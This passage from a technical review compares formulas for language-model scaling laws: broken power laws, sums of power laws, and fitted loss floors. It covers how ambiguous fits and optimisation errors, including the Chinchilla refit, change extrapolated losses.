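| 1.07 billion | 1.71% | 0.166% | 0.097% |

Adding a floor to the pure power law cuts the average error from 1.4% to 0.10%, and allowing breaks as well only cuts it to 0.07%. For the smallest model, the formula without breaks is more accurate. A floor can therefore account for almost all the curvature in these five curves. Each curve is also for a fixed model size, so even a clear break in one would not show that the compute-optimal frontier breaks.

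The small advantage disappeared in an independent refit. In *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) fitted the same formulas to the same five curves. The average error was again 0.10% for the power law plus floor, but 0.16% for the broken law. They also fitted 192 curves of loss or perplexity (the exponential of the loss) from many published language models. There the broken law's average error was 10.0%, against 5.5% for the power law plus floor and 7.3% for the pure power law, though they left out a few fits with the floor that failed. On curves with double descent, the broken law was much more accurate, with an error of 4.7% against 11.4% for the power law plus floor.

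### Can enough segments fit anything?

Caballero and colleagues agree that a formula made of enough short power laws can fit any smooth curve, which raises the objection that a good fit is no evidence that the curve really has breaks. They reply that the formula also predicts held-out points well and usually needs very few breaks to do so.

They suggest using the same logic to choose the number of breaks. They set aside the last few of the points available for fitting, fit curves with different numbers of breaks to the rest, and keep the number that best predicts the points set aside. They don't use the test points to make this choice. A spurious break should make the predictions for the set-aside points worse, so this procedure should usually reject it.

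The reply answers the charge of overfitting for many of the downstream curves, but the method's results depend heavily on how the fit is done. Lee and colleagues report that the code they received did not include the procedure for choosing the number of breaks, and that they got no reply when they asked for details. They tried four versions of the procedure based on the paper's description, and the average error on double descent curves ranged from 3.8% to 9.9%. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that fits to noisy training curves were unstable until the researchers smoothed the data and fixed the floor at zero. Without a floor in the formula, the fit has to represent any flattening caused by a floor as a break.

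Some of the forecasts in the original paper also failed. On one image model's results for Caltech101, a set of object photographs, the broken law had an error of 19%, compared with 8% for a pure power law. Caballero and colleagues think that in such cases the last fitted points lay near or before a break, and there were too few points for the fitting program to distinguish a real break from noise.

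Researchers can also penalise a formula directly for its extra constants, as *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science* (2026) does with a statistical score called AICc, which also rewards a close fit. For the models in that study, a broken law without a floor best described how loss fell with more data, while a power law with a floor and no break best described how it fell with more parameters. A broken law can therefore score best even after a penalty for complexity, although these models learned from materials data and not from text.

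Predicting the error of larger models is a harder test of the formula. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained models that predict how a robot's actions will change what its cameras see. They took the lowest error at each compute budget for models with 22 million to 2 billion parameters, fitted four formulas to those values, and tested the fits on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The table gives the formulas' prediction errors, in thousandths, for recordings from a real robot and for a simulated kitchen.

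| Formula | Real robot | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Power law plus floor | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Broken power law, one break | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Unified scaling law (described below) | 1.4 | 5.7 |
| Power law with a steadily changing exponent, plus floor | 0.6 | 1.4 |

Adding one break to the simple formula halved its error, so a floor alone did not account for the shape of this frontier. But the most accurate formula has no break. Its exponent changes by the same amount with every tenfold increase in compute, and it has four constants, compared with six in the one-break formula. Good extrapolation from a broken law is therefore evidence that the reducible loss is curved on logarithmic axes, but weaker evidence that the curve consists of separate power laws.

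The choice of formula also changes how much improvement seems to remain. For the simulation, the simple formula gave a floor of 0.075, while the formula with the changing exponent gave 0.171 and the broken law gave nearly the same figure as that. For the real robot, at the largest budget of 9.5 × 10^22 FLOPs, the simple formula left a reducible error of about 0.037, while the formula with the changing exponent left about 0.005. Zholus and colleagues conclude that their models are close to saturation with their current training and data. These figures measure errors in predicted image features, so they can't be compared with loss on text.

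### Four-digit addition

Caballero and colleagues tested how far ahead a researcher can see a break by training a one-layer transformer to add four-digit numbers, using datasets of 144 to 1,008 examples. To get a smooth curve, they averaged more than 1,000 training runs at each dataset size. The results improve along one power law up to about 415 examples and then along a much steeper one.

They then fitted their formula to only the smaller datasets and tried to predict the rest of the curve. The prediction was accurate only if the fit included some datasets with at least 720 examples. That is about 1.7 times the size at which the break occurs, so the steeper stretch was already visible in the data.

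Noise could have been the reason, since even an average of 1,000 runs is not exact. Caballero and colleagues therefore repeated the test on noiseless points generated from the fitted formula. The fit still needed points up to about 415 examples, so removing the noise lowered the requirement only to the break.

The formula shows why. In the worked example above, the break at 10^24 FLOPs changes the loss at 10^23 FLOPs by about 0.0000004 nats. Porian and colleagues reported a measurement error of 0.002 nats for their held-out run, which is about 5,000 times larger. Even at 10^24 FLOPs the break adds only about 0.002 nats, and the difference first exceeds 0.01 nats at around 3 × 10^24 FLOPs. A developer with similar measurement error would have to train well past the break to notice it.

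A gradual break can be detected earlier. At a tenth of the break's compute, about 9% of the change in exponent has already happened with f = 1, compared with 0.01% with f = 0.25. Caballero and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to sharp breaks. They write that there is currently no way to extrapolate past a sharp break if it lies far enough beyond the largest run in the fit. They base this on what their fitting method could recover rather than on a mathematical proof, but no scaling ladder for large models comes close to the precision of the noiseless test.

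The result applies whether the break makes performance better or worse. The break in the addition curve was an improvement, so a developer who extrapolated from the small datasets would have been too pessimistic. A reducible-loss curve that is straight up to the largest run could therefore still break sharply in either direction just beyond it.

Results from before a sharp break are often useless for predicting what comes after it, so Caballero and colleagues suggest sometimes dropping the smallest runs before fitting. But when only one fitted point lies beyond the break, the earlier points are needed to determine the curve. When Lee and colleagues dropped early points by an automatic rule, the average error on the image curves rose from about 4% to almost 6%.

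### Breaks in several variables at once

A curve plotted against a single variable may not show what caused a break. If parameters and tokens both increase from one training run to the next, either could cause a change in slope. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extended the broken law to several variables, including parameters, dataset size, training steps and learning rate.

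With two variables, the loss forms a surface instead of a curve. On logarithmic axes, the surface consists of nearly flat sheets joined by smooth folds, which the researchers call hyperbreaks. For parameters N and tokens D, a fold lies where N^p · D^q reaches a fixed value, with p and q found by the fit, so the number of tokens at which a break occurs can depend on model size. The formula also adds terms, as Hoffmann's does, for cases where too few parameters or too little data limits the result. A sum of two power laws, which some authors also call "broken", is a special case here that can only become shallower as scale grows.

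The unified formula extrapolated best on 14 of 23 vision tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks. On the loss data from the Chinchilla experiments, its error on held-out points was 0.4%, compared with 1.7% for Hoffmann's own formula. That is a much bigger gain than the broken law's on the five language-modelling curves. However, this gain doesn't show that the Chinchilla frontier has a break. Hoffmann's formula fits the runs with the least compute poorly, so a more flexible formula could be more accurate just because it fits those runs better.

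The 2026 paper also has a better answer to the objection about flexibility. Caballero and colleagues compared the full formula with three simplified versions. With enough folds, all four can approximate any smooth surface equally well, but on the Chinchilla losses the simplest version had a forecast error of 1.0%, more than twice that of the full formula. The improvement must therefore come from how the full formula combines its terms. However, one of the simplified versions did best on each of the other nine vision tasks, and in the robot experiment the unified formula did worse than a single break.

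Fitting several variables at once does not remove the limit on predicting breaks. Caballero and colleagues repeated the noiseless test with a task in which a small network has to work out whether a hidden set of 4 bits, out of 40, contains an odd number of ones. The network makes no visible progress for the first few hundred steps. The fit again needed points close to each fold to predict past it. With several variables, though, a researcher can approach a fold from whichever direction takes the least compute, for example by training a small model for longer.

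### A range of curves

All these methods return a single best curve and don't show how many other curves would fit the same points. Lee and colleagues instead trained a network to return a probability for every possible value at each larger scale. They generated 1.6 million artificial scaling curves, some smooth, some with one to three breaks and some with double descent, and trained the network to predict the rest of each curve from its first part. Given a real curve, the network produces a central forecast and a band around it, and nobody has to choose the number of breaks.

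Its central forecasts were more accurate on average than the broken law's, with errors of 2.8% against 4.1% on the image curves and 2.7% against 10.0% on the 192 language-model curves. On the five language-modelling curves from the shared benchmark, however, its error was 0.13%, slightly worse than the 0.10% of a power law plus floor. Lee and colleagues suspect that these curves are so simple that training on more complicated shapes makes the network less accurate on them. Consistent with this, adding breaks to the artificial training curves lowered the error on image curves from 3.8% to 3.2% but left it at 1.5% on a group of language curves that included the five.

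For a loss curve that is still falling, the band shows only the uncertainty about the current stretch, assuming no new break follows. Lee and colleagues judged that a new break after a falling stretch is too hard to predict, because almost anything could happen next. When an artificial curve fell throughout, they therefore always cut it after its last break, so the network never had to predict a break beyond the cut. If a new break does follow in a real curve, the true loss can fall well outside the band, and the method gives no probability of that happening.

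## Sums of power laws: model families trained on FineWeb and the Pile

The formula of Caballero and colleagues multiplies power laws together, so its curve can turn either way at a break. Adding power laws is a simpler way to get a bent curve. If one part of the loss falls quickly with compute and another part falls slowly, the total is

L(C) = E + aC^(-p) + bC^(-q), with p larger than q

At small budgets the fast term, aC^(-p), provides most of the improvement. As it shrinks, the curve increasingly follows the slow term, bC^(-q). The curve has no elbow, and on a plot it looks much like an ordinary approach to a floor.

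### Two terms and a floor on FineWeb

Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, trained models with 45.7 million to 2.62 billion parameters on FineWeb, a public collection of web text. They were comparing optimizers, and their curve fits are in an appendix. Their training setup avoids most of the errors that distorted the 2020 curve. Every model saw 20 tokens per parameter, the warm-up took 2% of each run, and the learning rate decayed over the length of the run. They searched for the best learning rate at the smaller sizes and extrapolated the trend to the largest.

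With the output layer counted, the budgets run from about 1.4 × 10^17 to 7.8 × 10^20 FLOPs. For AdamW, the standard optimizer, they fitted two formulas, with C in petaflop-hours (3.6 × 10^18 FLOPs):

L = 1.042 + 2.164 C^(-0.074)

L = 0.106 + 0.405 C^(-0.211) + 2.68 C^(-0.030)

The single power law with a floor explains 99.71% of the variation in loss and the two-term formula 99.996%. A pure power law with no floor does worst, at 99.28%. According to the printed constants, the single law is about 0.07 nats below the two-term curve for the smallest model, slightly above it in the middle, and 0.02 nats below it for the largest. (Ferbach and colleagues describe the error at large budgets as an overestimate, but their constants give an underestimate.)

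The choice of optimizer does not explain the bend. Five optimizers gave almost the same pair of exponents, 0.211 to 0.218 for the fast term and 0.029 to 0.030 for the slow one. AdamW needed up to 40% more compute than the best of the five to reach the same loss, so the better optimizer lowered the curve without changing its long-run slope.

How compute is counted matters more. When Ferbach and colleagues left out the output layer, as Kaplan and colleagues had done, the single power law fitted as well as the two-term formula. Leaving it out divides the smallest model's compute by 3.7 but the largest model's by only 1.05, which straightens the curve. The fuller count still omits part of the attention computation, but adding it would raise compute by 24% for the smallest model and 13% for the largest, and these increases are too similar to straighten the curve.

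Any model family trained at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters should show some of the two-term shape. N and D then both grow as C^0.5, so Hoffmann's formula becomes a floor plus two power laws in C, with exponents of 0.17 and 0.14. These exponents are so close that the sum is hard to tell from a single power law. The exponents fitted on FineWeb differ by a factor of seven, so Hoffmann's constants cannot explain them. Another possible cause is an interaction between model size and data. *Skaling* reports that formulas that just add separate penalties for model size and data misjudge the loss at the edges of the range of runs, and that one extra constant for the interaction cuts the extrapolation error to between a third and two thirds of its previous value.

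### How a fading term imitates a floor

In the two-term fit, the fast term shrinks from 0.80 to 0.13 nats between the smallest and largest budgets, and the slow term shrinks from 2.95 to 2.28. Both fall by about 0.67 nats, but the fast term accounts for two thirds of the improvement at the smallest budget and less than a third at the largest. As a result, the local slope of the raw loss flattens from -0.067 to -0.038, even though the loss is still more than 2 nats above the fitted floor.

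A fit with a single power law has the same exponent along the whole curve, so only the floor can produce this flattening. The fit therefore raises the floor until the reducible share of the loss shrinks fast enough to match the measured slowdown.

The formula L = 1.75 + 1.44 C^(-0.117) matches the two-term curve to within 0.01 nats over the whole ladder, although its floor is more than 1.6 nats higher. The table compares the formula with the two published fits and extends all three to the compute budget of Llama 3 405B.

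| Compute (FLOPs) | Two terms, floor 0.106 | Published single law, floor 1.042 | Single law, floor 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 × 10^17 | 3.86 | 3.79 | 3.85 |
| 3.6 × 10^18 | 3.19 | 3.21 | 3.19 |
| 3.6 × 10^19 | 2.86 | 2.87 | 2.85 |
| 7.8 × 10^20 | 2.52 | 2.50 | 2.52 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.77 | 1.70 | 1.97 |

The published single law is probably not the best one available, which weakens the case for a second term. Ferbach and colleagues repeated the AdamW fit with different upper limits on the floor. A limit of 0.11 gave a floor of 0.013 and an exponent of 0.048, while a limit of 2.0 gave a floor of 0.885 and an exponent of 0.068. Their default limit, 95% of the lowest loss, gave a floor of 1.046 and an exponent of 0.074. The limit of 2.0 also allows a floor of 1.046, so a search that found the best value would have returned the same floor both times. The fitting program probably stopped too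 early. If so, the gap between 99.71% and 99.996% is partly due to a poor search.

Ferbach and colleagues argue that the two-term formula removes this sensitivity because the data, not an assumption, determine its floor. However, all their comparisons use the runs they fitted, and the appendix gives two sets of constants for the same AdamW curve. The other set has the same floor, with exponents of 0.191 and 0.027. The losses from the two sets differ by no more than about 0.002 nats at both ends and in the middle of the ladder, but by about 0.03 nats at the budget of Llama 3 405B.

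The two-term formula predicts a higher loss than the published single law at every budget from the top of the ladder to roughly 10^29 FLOPs, even though its floor is almost a nat lower. It can approach that floor only as its slow term shrinks. Once the fast term is negligible, halving the distance to the floor takes 2^(1/0.030), or about 10 billion, times as much compute. The same halving takes about 12,000 times as much with the published single law, and about 370 times with the floor at 1.75.

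### Why a sum of power laws can only flatten

The flattening in the two-term formula does not depend on its constants. Differentiating once proves that any sum of decreasing power laws with positive coefficients gets shallower on log-log axes, or stays straight if all the exponents are equal.

Write the loss as L = Σ aᵢC^(-γᵢ), with every aᵢ positive, and let x = ln C. Let wᵢ be the share of the loss that comes from term i, so the shares add up to 1. The steepness s, which is the local slope with its sign reversed, is

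s = -d(ln L)/dx = Σ wᵢγᵢ

The steepness is therefore the average of the exponents, weighted by how much loss each term still contributes. As compute grows, each term falls at its own rate γᵢ while the total falls at rate s, so the shares change as

dwᵢ/dx = wᵢ(s - γᵢ)

A term with an above-average exponent loses share and a term with a below-average exponent gains it. Putting this into the derivative of s gives

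ds/dx = Σ γᵢwᵢ(s - γᵢ) = s² - Σ wᵢγᵢ²

The right-hand side is minus the variance of the exponents, weighted by the same shares. A variance is never negative, so the steepness never increases. It stays constant only if all the exponents are the same, and otherwise it falls towards the smallest exponent in the sum.

A constant floor E fits the same description because it is a power law with an exponent of zero, EC^0. With one other term of exponent γ, the weighted average of the exponents is γ(L - E)/L, the local slope of an ordinary power law above a floor. A term with a small enough exponent is hard to distinguish from a floor. If the exponent is 0.001, the term shrinks by only 0.2% with each tenfold increase in compute, so it would look constant across any series of training runs a developer could afford, even though in principle it falls toward zero.

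A constant term can come from something other than the entropy of the text. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) splits the loss into three components and measures them in 32 models whose sizes span five orders of magnitude. Only one component, which the paper calls error-entropy, follows a power law. The other two hardly change with size, so they make up a growing share of the loss in larger models and flatten the curve as a constant term would.

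The proof also shows that if well-measured raw loss gets steeper anywhere on log-log axes, no sum of positive, decreasing power laws can describe it. The four-digit addition curve of Caballero and colleagues turns sharply downward, which rules out such a sum.

### Material that models learn at different rates

Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*, give a reason to expect several exponents. Training text mixes kinds of material such as web pages, code and mathematics. In their model, each kind adds its own penalty to the loss, and each falls as a power of the number of tokens of that kind. A penalty with a large exponent soon becomes negligible. The remaining loss then comes mostly from material the language model learns slowly, so further training reduces the total loss only at that slower rate.

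For example, suppose that the mixture stays fixed, each kind of material starts with a penalty of 1 nat, and the exponents are 0.18, 0.42 and 0.85, which Zhao and Ren use in a simulation.

| Training tokens | Slow (0.18) | Medium (0.42) | Fast (0.85) | Total | Steepness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting amount | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.48 |
| 100 times as many | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
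| 10,000 times as many | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

The total loss flattens because the material that improved quickly has little left to improve. This happens even though none of the three kinds of material becomes harder to learn at any point and the loss has no floor.

A developer can respond by changing the mixture. Zhao and Ren show that the best mixture shifts towards the slow material as the token budget grows. In their simulation, following this schedule took 35% fewer tokens than sampling every kind equally. They also prove that the effective exponent still falls even with the best mixture at every budget, so the loss curve still bends.

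Their model may also help explain the curvature that Hoffmann and colleagues saw in the best model size. If the data penalty falls more and more slowly, a developer gains by putting a growing share of any increase in compute into tokens, so the best model size grows more slowly than a power law. Zhao and Ren refitted 245 of the Chinchilla runs after removing those with a loss above 3.15. Using only models with up to 4 billion parameters, they found that the best size grows as C^0.56. Using all the models, they found C^0.48. The exponent falls, as the theory predicts, but the published data do not include each run's learning-rate schedule, so poor settings in the smaller runs could have contributed.

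Networks of different sizes represent the same text differently, which can have a similar effect, and here the theory allows an exception to the flattening rule. Zhao and Ren derive a three-term formula for the penalty from limited model size. The third term is negative and comes from the way a finite model blurs patterns too fine for it to resolve. This term shrinks fastest, and as it does, it can temporarily steepen the local slope before the curve settles to its final exponent. The proof above does not cover this case because it assumes positive coefficients.

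The mechanism is plausible, but neither the FineWeb nor the Pile experiments test it directly, because fitting two exponents to an average loss curve does not identify two kinds of text. A direct test would measure the loss on each kind of text separately across models of increasing scale and check that each curve is straight. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* points out that averaging over tokens hides differences between kinds of text, so a smooth average curve is no evidence that the separate curves behave alike.

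### A missing constant in the Pythia models

Zhao and Ren also tested simple formulas on Pythia, a family of eight models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained the models on the Pile, a mixture of web pages, books, code and scientific papers. Zhao and Ren fitted each formula to the LAMBADA loss of the five smallest models, up to 1.4 billion parameters, and used it to predict the same loss for the models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion. LAMBADA tests how well a model predicts the last word of a passage.

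A power law without a floor predicted a loss 0.50 nats too low for the 12-billion-parameter model. Its average error was 21.98% over 42 evaluations of the three large models at different stages of training. Adding a constant as the floor cut the error to 5.89%. On a second set of Pythia models, trained on a version of the Pile with duplicates removed, the constant cut the error from 22.13% to 10.22%.

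In these forecasts, a straight line fitted to the small models predicted too low a loss, and adding a constant corrected most of the error. The forecasts do not establish that the constant is a true lower limit on the loss.

Adding more power terms made the predictions worse. A version with five constants lowered the error on the small models from 2.7% to 2.1%, but raised the error on the large ones to 33.4%, or 23.3% for the models trained without duplicates. Both errors were higher than with no floor. The five small models cover only a 20-fold range of sizes, over which power laws with similar exponents have almost the same shape. The fit can therefore combine large positive and negative terms that cancel within that range but not outside it. Zhao and Ren calculate that adding more model sizes within the same range would help little, while widening the range would help a lot.

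### A constant or a slow term

Both groups reject a straight line on log-log axes for their models, but they disagree about what should replace it. Ferbach and colleagues added a second power term, which reduced the floor to nearly zero, while Zhao and Ren got their best predictions from a single power term plus a constant. The FineWeb ladder covers about a 5,000-fold range of compute, so it is more likely to separate two exponents than the five small Pythia models are. But its second term has not been tested on a held-out run, and the extra terms that Zhao and Ren tried failed that test.

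The constants from the two cases also measure different things. Ferbach and colleagues increased parameters and tokens together, so their curve approximates the compute-optimal frontier. Every Pythia model was trained on about 300 billion tokens, over 4,000 per parameter for the smallest and about 25 for the largest. When only model size varies, the penalty for limited data is the same at every point, so it becomes part of the fitted floor. With Hoffmann's constants, that penalty would be about 0.25 nats at 300 billion tokens, and more data would reduce it.

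The test texts differ as well. LAMBADA tests only last words that depend on a whole passage, and loss on those words does not necessarily fall at the same rate as average loss on web text. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that changing the validation text can change which of two training collections appears to give faster improvement. A floor on LAMBADA is therefore weak evidence about whether the floor on FineWeb is 0.1 or 1.75.

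Both model families also stop far below the compute budgets where the answer matters most. The largest FineWeb run used about 1/49,000 of the compute of Llama 3 405B, and the largest Pythia model used about 1/1,800. Leading training runs often exceed 10^25 FLOPs (*Predictable Scale*, 2025), and findings from small experiments often fail to carry over to them. The fitted floor could include an even slower term, or the slow term on FineWeb could itself level off.

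A fairly modest experiment could start to distinguish the two-term formula from the single law with a floor of 1.75. At ten times the largest FineWeb budget, about 7.8 × 10^21 FLOPs, the two-term formula predicts a loss of about 2.31 nats and the single law predicts about 2.34. At a hundred times the budget, the predictions differ by nearly 0.06 nats, about 30 times the measurement error that Porian and colleagues reported for their held-out run.

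## One set of runs, many fits: a low floor or a high one

On the FineWeb ladder, a two-term formula with a floor of about 0.1 and a single power law with a floor of 1.75 agree to within 0.01 nats at every measured budget. Two single power laws can also match closely over the measured budgets and have different floors, so this kind of disagreement doesn't require an extra term.

### Two curves that meet twice

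Let curve A have a floor of 1.7, an exponent of 0.15 and a loss of 3.0 nats at 10^19 FLOPs. Curve B has a floor of 1.4 and starts from the same point. At 10^21 FLOPs, A has fallen to 2.352. For B to meet it there, B's reducible loss has to fall from 1.6 to 0.952 nats over a hundredfold increase in compute, which takes an exponent of about 0.113. With C in units of 10^19 FLOPs, the curves are

A: L = 1.7 + 1.3 C^(-0.150)

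B: L = 1.4 + 1.6 C^(-0.113)

| Compute (FLOPs) | Curve A | Curve B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | 4.294 | 4.090 | 0.203 |
| 10^18 | 3.536 | 3.475 | 0.062 |
| 10^19 | 3.000 | 3.000 | 0 |
| 10^20 | 2.620 | 2.634 | -0.014 |
| 10^21 | 2.352 | 2.352 | 0 |
| 10^22 | 2.161 | 2.134 | 0.027 |
| 10^23 | 2.027 | 1.966 | 0.061 |
| 10^25 | 1.864 | 1.737 | 0.127 |

Between the two meeting points, the curves are never more than 0.014 nats apart. Shifting B down slightly, so that it runs just below A at both ends and just above it in the middle, would halve this maximum gap. B has more reducible loss, but that loss shrinks more slowly, and over a hundredfold range the two differences nearly cancel.

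They stop cancelling at larger budgets. Fit B predicts a loss of 1.8 at about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOPs, while fit A predicts it at about 2.7 × 10^26, some 120 times more. B's predicted loss falls below 1.7 at 2.8 × 10^25 FLOPs, which is less compute than Llama 3 405B took to train, while A's never falls that low. A developer whose model has a loss of 1.8 nats could reduce it by at most another 0.1 nats if A is right, or 0.4 if B is.

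Three runs show why the floor is hard to estimate. Between 10^19 and 10^20 FLOPs, B falls by 0.366 nats, and over the next factor of ten it falls by 0.282. If loss follows a power law above a floor, the drop over each factor of ten is a fixed fraction r of the previous drop. For B, r is 0.771. The remaining drops therefore add up to 0.282 × r/(1 - r), or 0.952 nats. Subtracting this from the last measured loss gives the floor of 1.4. For A, r is 0.708.

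The factor r/(1 - r) magnifies small errors in the losses. Porian and colleagues reported an error of 0.002 nats for their held-out run. If each of the three losses has an independent error of that size, B's floor is uncertain by about 0.07 nats. More runs would average out this noise, but not an error that depends on scale. Suppose B is the true curve and poor tuning adds 0.033 nats to the loss of the smallest run only. Fitting the three runs then gives a floor of 1.67 and an exponent of 0.15, which is nearly curve A. Porian and colleagues found tuning effects more than ten times as large as that increase at their lowest compute budgets.

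### Searching for every good fit

*Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) presents a way to find all the curves that fit a ladder of training runs almost as well as the best one.

Most researchers follow the method of the Chinchilla paper. They compare the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses and average a penalty for the gaps. This average is the misfit. (Mlodozeniec and Frei call it the fitting loss, which is easy to confuse with the loss of the models.) A program starts from a grid of guesses for the curve's constants, adjusts each guess until the misfit stops falling, and keeps the result with the smallest misfit. The misfit can have several separate low points, so the program may miss the lowest one, and researchers can't tell from the search how far off the result is.

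Mlodozeniec and Frei used branch and bound, a search that eliminates whole ranges of constants at once. They rewrote the formula so that raising any of its constants raises the predicted loss for every run in the ladder. For a single power law, the rewritten constants are the floor, the reducible loss at the smallest budget, and e^(-γ), which increases as the exponent γ decreases. When each constant is limited to a range, the predicted losses are therefore lowest with every constant at its minimum and highest with every constant at its maximum.

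One box might contain curves with floors from 1.6 to 1.7, reducible losses at 10^19 FLOPs from 1.3 to 1.4, and exponents from 0.14 to 0.15. At 10^21 FLOPs, those curves predict losses between 2.25 and 2.43 nats, so if the measured loss is 2.50, they all miss it by more than 0.06. Adding up the smallest possible miss for each run gives a lower bound on the misfit of every curve in the box. If that bound is worse than the best fit found so far, the search discards the box. Otherwise it splits the box in two and tests each half. It stops when no remaining box could improve on the best fit by more than a chosen tolerance.

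A variant of the search puts an upper bound on the loss that near-best curves predict at some large budget. It takes the boxes in order, starting with the one that allows the highest loss at that budget, and stops when the next box contains only near-best curves. A matching search gives a lower bound, and the prediction of every near-best curve lies between the two.

### A 74.6-fold gap on synthetic data

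Mlodozeniec and Frei first tried the method on ten artificial losses between 10^17 and 10^21 FLOPs, with 2% random noise. They found two fits of a power law plus a floor whose misfits differed by less than 0.12%. The better one was within 0.02% of the lowest possible misfit. At 3 × 10^23 FLOPs, 300 times the largest budget in the data, the two curves differed by a factor of 74.6 in the compute required to reach the same loss.

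Better optimisation could not have settled this, because both fits match the data almost perfectly by the standard measure. However, Mlodozeniec and Frei designed the data to be ambiguous, and the exponents are two to three times those usually fitted to text. The result shows that near-equal fits can diverge this far, but not how often they do so on real ladders.

The forecast band includes only fits within 1% of the best misfit, which is a strict tolerance. In an ordinary least-squares fit of three constants to ten points, a squared error about 14% above the minimum corresponds to one standard error, so a statistician would accept many more curves.

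Even so, the band misses the true value at 3 × 10^23 FLOPs. Its forecasts there run from 0.120 to 0.239, but the curve that generated the data is at about 0.045, according to its printed constants. That curve has a break at 1.7 × 10^18 FLOPs, where the exponent drops from 0.474 to 0.331, but it has no floor. Every near-best fit represented the flattening at the break as a floor. A complete list of good fits therefore covers only the uncertainty within one formula, not the possibility that the formula is wrong.

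### 14-fold to 146-fold gaps on four real ladders

The real ladders were 149 runs by researchers at Apple, 123 from the Chinchilla paper, 133 from Meta's Llama 3 report, and the 81 runs of Delphi, a public suite of models, that used the least compute. For each ladder, Mlodozeniec and Frei fitted Hoffmann's five-constant formula in the standard way, from 3,125 starting points. They then searched for other constants that fitted the same runs at least as well and gave the highest or lowest loss at 300 times the ladder's largest budget, with 20 tokens per parameter. The compute predicted for the same loss differed between the two extreme curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the ladder. Curves A and B are a mild case, since they differ by a factor of only 3.6 at 300 times the larger of their two shared budgets.

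Part of this range comes from poor optimisation. The branch-and-bound search showed that the standard fits had misfits 2% to 180% above the lowest possible. If the standard program had found the exact minimum, no other curve would have fitted better, and the range would have shrunk to almost nothing. Its width therefore depends on how far from the minimum the program stopped, as well as on how little the data constrain the curve. A finer grid of starting points usually narrowed the range, but on the Llama 3 runs a grid of 32 gave a better fit than the grid of 3,125. Ferbach and colleagues probably had a similar problem, since their fitted floor moved with the upper limit they allowed for it.

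The least-squares comparison helps separate the two causes. With five constants and 81 to 149 runs, one standard error corresponds to a misfit about 0.7% to 1.3% above the minimum. An excess of 180% is far outside that, so most of the range on the worst-fitted ladder probably comes from the optimiser. An excess of 2% is between one and two standard errors, so most of the gap on that ladder, which was still at least 14-fold, is probably real ambiguity. The comparison is only approximate, because the standard penalty is not a squared error and the runs share systematic errors.

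Two other limitations work in opposite directions. Mlodozeniec and Frei found the extreme curves on the real ladders by local search, because the certified search needed too much computation for five constants at such tight tolerances, so the full ranges are at least as wide as those they found. But they fitted a formula with no interaction between parameters and tokens to runs that may have one. They also had only one training run for each point, so they could not set the tolerance from measured noise.

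### Chinchilla's floor after a refit

The best-known loss floor, the one in Hoffmann's formula, is partly the result of an optimisation error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have the original losses, so they refitted the formula to 245 runs recovered from a figure in the Chinchilla paper. They read model size and compute from each dot's position and loss from its colour. The colour scale limited the precision of each loss to about 0.01 nats. They left out five runs with very few tokens per parameter, whose losses were up to 70% higher than those of other models with similar compute.

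| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Parameter exponent, α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| Token exponent, β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Frontier exponent, γ | 0.155 | 0.178 |

Besiroglu and colleagues found two causes for the difference. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the fitting penalty over runs instead of summing it, which made every improvement hundreds of times smaller, so the fitting program stopped too early. One of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors confirmed this. The paper also rounded its printed constants. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 raises the token penalty by about 13% at 10^11 tokens. Rounding explains most of the poor fit, but the unrounded constants still fit significantly worse than the new ones.

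The baseline that Mlodozeniec and Frei used also averages the penalty and keeps the program's default stopping rule, so it probably has the same fault. If it does, a simple change of scale would remove some of the excess misfit they measured.

At 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs, the budget of Llama 3 405B, the frontier is at 1.81 nats with the original constants and 1.89 with the revised ones. The original curve is already below the revised floor at that point. The revised curve is closer to its own floor, about 0.07 nats above it instead of 0.12, and halving that gap takes about 49 times the compute instead of 88 because the revised exponent is larger. Curve A also combines a higher floor with a larger exponent.

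The revised floor has a standard error of 0.03, so the original value is four standard errors away. That error covers only random variation between runs and assumes the formula is right. Restoring the five omitted runs, 2% of the data, raises the floor to 1.89, a change of more than two standard errors. Those runs have fewer than about 0.4 tokens per parameter, far from any sensible allocation of compute. Their effect on the estimated limit for an infinitely large and well-trained model suggests that the formula has the wrong shape at the edges of the data.

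The advice on dividing compute between model size and training data held up better. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, but the revised ones imply about 20, which agrees with the other two analyses in the Chinchilla paper. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested the original method under various perturbations and also found its advice robust. A developer can get the allocation right without knowing the floor, because the floor does not affect which model size is best.

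### A formula whose floor is near zero

The choice of formula can matter more than the optimiser. *Predictable Scale* introduced the Farseer law, in which the benefit of more data depends on model size:

L(N,D) = exp(sN^q + S) + exp(bN^p + Q) · D^(-a(N))

The first term is the loss that a model of size N would have with unlimited data. The second is the penalty for limited data, and its exponent, a(N), changes with N. The formula can have a floor even though it has no separate constant for one. If q is negative, sN^q approaches zero as N grows, and the first term levels off at exp(S). If q is positive and s is negative, the first term falls toward zero.

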